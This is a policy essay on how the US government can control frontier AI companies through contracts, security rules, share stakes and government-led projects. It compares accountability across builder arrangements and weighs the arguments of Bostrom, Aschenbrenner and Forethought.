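In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that the US government already controls its main weapons makers closely while owning almost none of their shares. He lists the methods it uses, roughly in order of increasing control, and most of them would work on an AI company too.

Large contracts give a government influence over a company that sells mainly to it. Lockheed Martin depends on the Pentagon in this way, but the leading AI companies do not. An agreement with a $200 million ceiling gives the Pentagon little influence over OpenAI, which private investors value at more than $850 billion. The supply-chain designation against Anthropic was more threatening because it put the company's sales to other customers at risk.

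The government decides who gets a security clearance, which technology foreigners may see and which foreign investors may buy large stakes. It also stations inspectors at defence factories. For an AI company, these security conditions could determine which researchers may work on a model.

The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. It is doubtful that the Act also lets the government demand an AI model without safeguards, since that would dictate how a company designs its product, not just which orders it fills first. Hegseth threatened to use the Act this way against Anthropic but never did, so no court has ruled on the question.

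The control a government gains from owning shares depends on the rights attached to them. The U.S. government owns 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel but has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its single "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad.

Through an exclusive contract, the government can choose one company to build a system and decide who else may have it, as it does with advanced fighter jets. This gives officials control over the product's future but makes the company hard to replace.

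When a company runs a state-owned site, the state can change the operator without moving the work. It therefore controls the project much as an owner would, even though it does not own the company.

The AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke call the gradual use of such methods "soft nationalization". They argued in 2024 that a government takeover of the whole industry was unlikely because the companies were too large and too closely tied to the rest of the economy, and because officials feared losing the pace that competition brings. They expected the government to add one form of control after another as its national security concerns grew, until regulation and nationalization became hard to tell apart. Their list of thirteen kinds of control also includes government liaisons inside companies, seats on boards, approval of large training runs and limits on customers.

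Events have mostly fitted Cheng and Katzke's account. By the end of 2026 the government had influenced contract terms, customers and release dates but had not taken over a frontier AI company. Cheng and Katzke did not expect the government to slow American AI unless rivals such as China agreed to do the same, yet in June 2026 it held up releases, though apparently not research. They also described control as something the government imposes, while OpenAI itself proposed giving the government shares.

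The method officials choose matters a great deal for accountability, because contract terms and informal requests can give the government much the same control as a licensing law, without a vote in Congress or published rules.

### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to produce COVID-19 vaccines quickly. The program is a useful precedent because the state took a large role in private companies' plans without buying the companies. The health and defence departments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. They also used the Defense Production Act to move vaccine makers ahead of other buyers of scarce supplies. The companies kept their patents and management.

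Several of the largest agreements went through Advanced Technology International, the consortium manager that also handles much of the Pentagon's prototype work. They included $1.95 billion to Pfizer for 100 million vaccine doses, $1.6 billion to Novavax and up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK. These were other transaction agreements, under which large-scale manufacturing legally counted as a prototype project. Moderna sold its doses under a standard contract.

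The public lost access to some records, at least for a time. Spending data listed the consortium manager as the recipient, so someone searching for Pfizer would not have found its largest government deal. The government released a redacted copy of the Pfizer agreement in November 2020, four months after the parties signed it. In 2021, GAO found that the health department had also reported some of its own other transaction agreements as ordinary contracts.

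The public may have lost fewer legal protections than critics said. They complained that Pfizer's agreement left out "march-in rights", which let the government license an invention developed with federal research money to other makers if the company fails to make it available. But Pfizer had refused federal research money, and a standard contract to buy doses would probably not have given the government those rights either. A clearer loss was the rules on cost accounting and cost data, which do not apply to "other transaction" agreements like Pfizer's. Officials could still have asked for the figures, but outsiders could not easily tell whether $19.50 a dose was a fair price.

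Outsourcing also weakened the rules on conflicts of interest. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientific adviser, worked as a contractor for one dollar. This let him keep about $10 million of shares in GSK, his former employer, which a government employee in his position would probably have had to sell. GSK was a partner in one of the vaccines the programme paid for.

Patients who believed a vaccine had injured them could rarely sue the manufacturer because of a 2005 law on public health emergencies, which protects officials as well as companies and would have applied however the government bought the doses. GAO kept its access to records and reported on the programme repeatedly. Political responsibility was also clear, since President Trump often promoted the programme and wanted credit for it.

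Little of the work was classified, so most of the losses therefore came from the type of agreement and the use of a middleman rather than from secrecy. The middleman's role in spending data would have been easy to correct. Voters could still judge the vaccines despite the four-month wait for Pfizer's agreement because they could see them working, whereas they might never see a military AI model.

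### Shares in AI companies

President Trump said in June 2026 that he was exploring ways to give the public a stake in the leading AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed his interest more to a desire for profit than to populism. His administration had already taken stakes in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms, often in return for federal money that Congress had meant to provide without taking equity.

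OpenAI had been negotiating with the administration for more than a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. In July the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* put the stake's value at about $42.6 billion. Sam Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

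Senator Bernie Sanders proposed far more public control. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies, those with annual sales above $200 million (Fortune, 2026). A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public's half came from the AI business. A seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block decisions that harm the public (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

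As far as news coverage shows, neither proposal had produced a public stake in a frontier AI company by early December 2026. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described OpenAI's talks as "very preliminary" in July, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Congress has not passed Sanders's bill. The administration kept investing in other companies, and on 1 December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported that Trump had also raised the idea of investing in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

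The most serious objection is that a government with shares in a company has a financial reason to go easy on it. If the Treasury gains when OpenAI's shares rise, officials have a motive to approve a model they might otherwise delay. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, adds that the government would also be the company's customer, regulator and competition authority. Kalash also worries that a public stake could become an excuse to rescue a failing company at taxpayers' expense.

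Other critics doubt that the government needs a stake. Some investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. A tax on AI companies would raise money for the public without making the government a part-owner, though it would not give the public a vote in how the companies behave.

Existing stakes are poorly recorded. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, July 2026) lists 30 deals across at least four agencies, which keep no central list. Only one of the four, the Development Finance Corporation, had clear legal authority to own shares, and Congress had designed that authority for projects in developing countries. Some of the companies are not publicly traded and file no reports with the securities regulator, so there is little public record of those holdings. Federal budgets record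 a share purchase as money spent, and no budget document shows that the Intel stake had risen from $8.9 billion to $42 billion.

The government's share agreement with Intel also cancelled two protections in an earlier grant, which had let the government recover money if Intel broke the grant's terms and share in unexpected profits. The shares rose so far that the government may well have made a good bargain, but it gave up two ways of holding the company to its promises.

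The 2008 bank rescue shows that the government can supervise such holdings better. Congress gave that programme an oversight panel, regular GAO audits and its own special inspector general, who reported to Congress every quarter. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that the public could not see what banks were doing with the money.

Kalash would put any government stake in an AI company in a separate public fund, limit or suspend its voting rights, and keep it away from the ministries that buy or regulate AI. These are sensible protections against conflicts of interest, but they would leave the fund with almost no say in what the company does, making the stake an investment rather than partial nationalization.

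Sanders's commission would have real control, and it would be easier to hold to account than any of the existing stakes because the Senate would have to confirm its members. Its independence would depend heavily on whether the president could dismiss those members, as he dismissed the inspectors general in 2025. Any stake would also pass to the next president. Mueller (2026) writes in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how they could use the current holdings after the 2028 election.

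### How likely is a government-led project?

The government could gain control by owning shares in companies, or it could direct the building of an advanced AI system and hire companies to do the work. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a workshop that tried to estimate how likely the second approach is.

The organisers asked participants how likely it was that the first AI system to speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold would come from a government-led project, assuming that it was built in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the system and acquired the finished version to use as it saw fit. On average, participants put the chance at 34 percent.

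| Form of the government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium of laboratories that the government coordinates | 14% |
| One private company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A single government laboratory | 4% |
| A private project that the government takes over partway through | 4% |
| One private company that the government legally compels | 3% |

Twenty-three of the 34 points went to a consortium or a single contractor, both of which would probably rely on agreements with companies. Participants thought the government would prefer to draw on talent across the industry rather than favor one company. They thought a government laboratory was unlikely because such laboratories were far behind the companies in staff and computing power.

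One participant noted that a consortium might need only coordination and no government money. That may make it easier to set up, but it would also take away Congress's strongest means of control, which is the power to withhold funding.

Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy met online for three hours. After some training in estimating probabilities, each privately gave estimates and reasons. They then saw one another's answers under pseudonyms, examined historical data and discussed their disagreements before giving final figures. The organisers averaged these without pressing for a consensus.

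The historical data covered 35 American technologies. By the organisers' definition, the government led 23 percent of past AI developments and 78 percent of very expensive projects. Weighting all five categories of technology equally gave a 59 percent chance of a government-led project. Most participants raised their estimates after seeing this but stayed well below 59 percent, partly because they expected AI to advance faster than the government could organise a project.

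The 34 percent figure is a rough guide at best. On average, participants gave a range of 11 to 61 percent. The experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28, and discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. There is little evidence of how accurate such exercises are over a decade. The workshop also took place before the disputes of 2026, which might have moved participants in either direction. Trump's readiness to intervene makes a government project seem more likely, while the speed of private progress leaves less time to start one.

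The strict definition also excludes most of the arrangements this section describes. A project would still count as private if officials delayed the company's release, owned a tenth of its shares or bought a copy of its finished model. The 34 percent is therefore not an estimate of the likelihood of partial nationalization, which has arguably begun in its milder forms.

Participants also gave a 46 percent chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a government-led project, rather than a civilian body such as the Department of Energy. That choice would affect public access to records, because the Pentagon has no equivalent of the Department of Energy's rules on contractors' records.

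### One model, four builders

Suppose the Department of Defense wants an AI model that reads satellite images to warn of missile launches, and the same people write the same code for it in four different settings. The images are classified, but many of the test reports are not. During a conflict, the model raises a false alarm, soldiers fire in response, and civilians die.

The people who build a model for national security work could be employed under four arrangements. In the first, they are civil servants at a government laboratory. In the second, they work for a company that runs a government-owned site under the Department of Energy's record rules. In the third, they work for a private firm with a $50 million other transaction agreement, which ordinarily gives the Government Accountability Office access to records. In the fourth, their firm built the model with its investors' money and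 sells it as a commercial product, and the government owns a tenth of the firm's shares but has no vote or board seat.

| Builder | Records | Audit | Courts | Political responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-service laboratory | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Contractor-run state site | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair |
| Private firm under an other transaction | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair |
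| Firm part-owned by the state | Weak | Weak | Strong on paper | Weak |

A reporter could request the laboratory's unclassified test reports because they are agency records from the day someone writes them. At the state-owned site, the Department of Energy's rules would make most of the same reports available. The reporter could not get the other two firms' reports until officials obtained copies. A firm does not become an agency when the government owns a tenth of it. Sanders's plan might have a different result, because FOIA covers government-controlled corporations and a court might decide that a half-owned company is one.

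Auditors would have full access at the laboratory if the inspector general were independent. The contract for the state site would require its operator to open its books. GAO's access rule, with its exceptions for newcomers, would apply to the firm under the other transaction, and the inspector general could subpoena that firm. The inspector general could also subpoena the part-owned firm, but the government's shares would give auditors no access if the agreement, like Intel's, included no right to information. Auditors could examine the officials who bought the shares more easily than they could examine the firm.

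The order in the courts column is almost reversed. Families of the dead could not win damages for a wartime mistake by the government's own laboratory. They could sue the company operating the state site or the firm under the other transaction, but either could argue that it had followed military specifications. The government might also cover the site operator's legal costs. The part-owned firm would have the weakest defence, because it designed its product for the market and the government specified little. It still scores only "on paper" because the families would need evidence about the model, which the government could claim was a state secret.

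Voters could assign blame most easily at the laboratory, which answers to a department head. At the state site, the department could partly blame the operator. With the other transaction, the secretary who approved the programme would be responsible, but the agreement might be hard to trace if it ran through a consortium. Responsibility would be hardest to establish at the part-owned firm. Officials could say they were passive investors, the firm could say its largest customer and part-owner had pressed it to sell early, and a different agency might hold the shares.

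The scores shouldn't be added, because a strong score in one column does not make up for a weak one in another. If the department classified every test report, the difference in public records would nearly disappear, but those in audit and political responsibility would remain.

The contractor-run site comes closest to the civil-service laboratory in accountability, mostly because of rules that could apply elsewhere. The Pentagon could adopt the same record rules for other transaction agreements, and a share agreement could give GAO access to the company's records and name the official responsible for the government's stake. A standing law would be more reliable than either, because a company with the best model may be able to refuse terms that the law does not require.

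### A second veto or one centre of power

Some writers think state involvement in AI development would add a check on companies, while others fear it would remove one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes the strongest case for government leadership in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to become decisive in war and doubts that private companies can protect their models from Chinese spies. He also thinks that elected officials acting under the Constitution should control such systems, not a company's chief executive. He predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 (AGI is AI with general abilities at least equal to a person's). He imagines a partnership like the Pentagon's with its big suppliers, not a literal seizure of companies.

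His argument about elected command, which Pentagon officials also used against Anthropic, is persuasive but incomplete. Government leadership makes a project accountable only if Congress and the courts know enough about it to act. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that even they learned little. Vice President Harry Truman found out about it only after President Roosevelt died. A secret AI project could likewise be accountable to almost nobody but the president.

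Bostrom prefers AI companies that investors around the world can own and that the American government regulates, perhaps with close supervision or a formal partnership. He claims one advantage is a "dual veto", in which the company and the government each have real power over the other. He also thinks a company is more open to scrutiny than a project run by the security services.

Recent events suggest that the government's veto is stronger than the companies'. The government could delay or restrict the companies' models, whereas Anthropic's refusal mainly led the Pentagon to use other suppliers. A company that was the only supplier would have a much stronger veto, but it would also have much more power over the government. The more closely a government controls a company through contracts and shares, the less independent the company's refusals are.

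*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that Western governments would probably do more harm than good by combining all advanced AI development in one project, because this would concentrate power, but stresses that the question is very uncertain. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, because a president has limited attention to divide among them.

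Laws and contracts could limit such a project, for example by letting many companies sell services based on its models. Forethought replies that a powerful project or government could later drop these limits because they would be matters of policy, whereas competing companies have to keep selling to survive. The same objection applies to the record and audit terms proposed above, since the officials who can add them to a contract can usually remove them.

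Forethought's concern applies most strongly to an exclusive contract or a consortium that merges the leading laboratories. It applies less to small stakes in several companies that keep competing, though a single shareholder with influence over all of them could still discourage them from criticising one another or the government. Aschenbrenner could answer that competing companies may neglect safety and security to stay ahead. Forethought accepts that a single project would reduce racing among Western companies, but suggests that regulation could achieve much of the same reduction. It also doubts that a single project would be safer from spies, because its better defences would be met by more determined attacks.

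On accountability alone, the evidence somewhat favours several companies under public rules over one merged project. A second veto helps the public only if outsiders can learn that it was used, as they did when Anthropic sued. If a supplier under an exclusive contract had objected in a classified meeting and then given way, voters would probably never have known.
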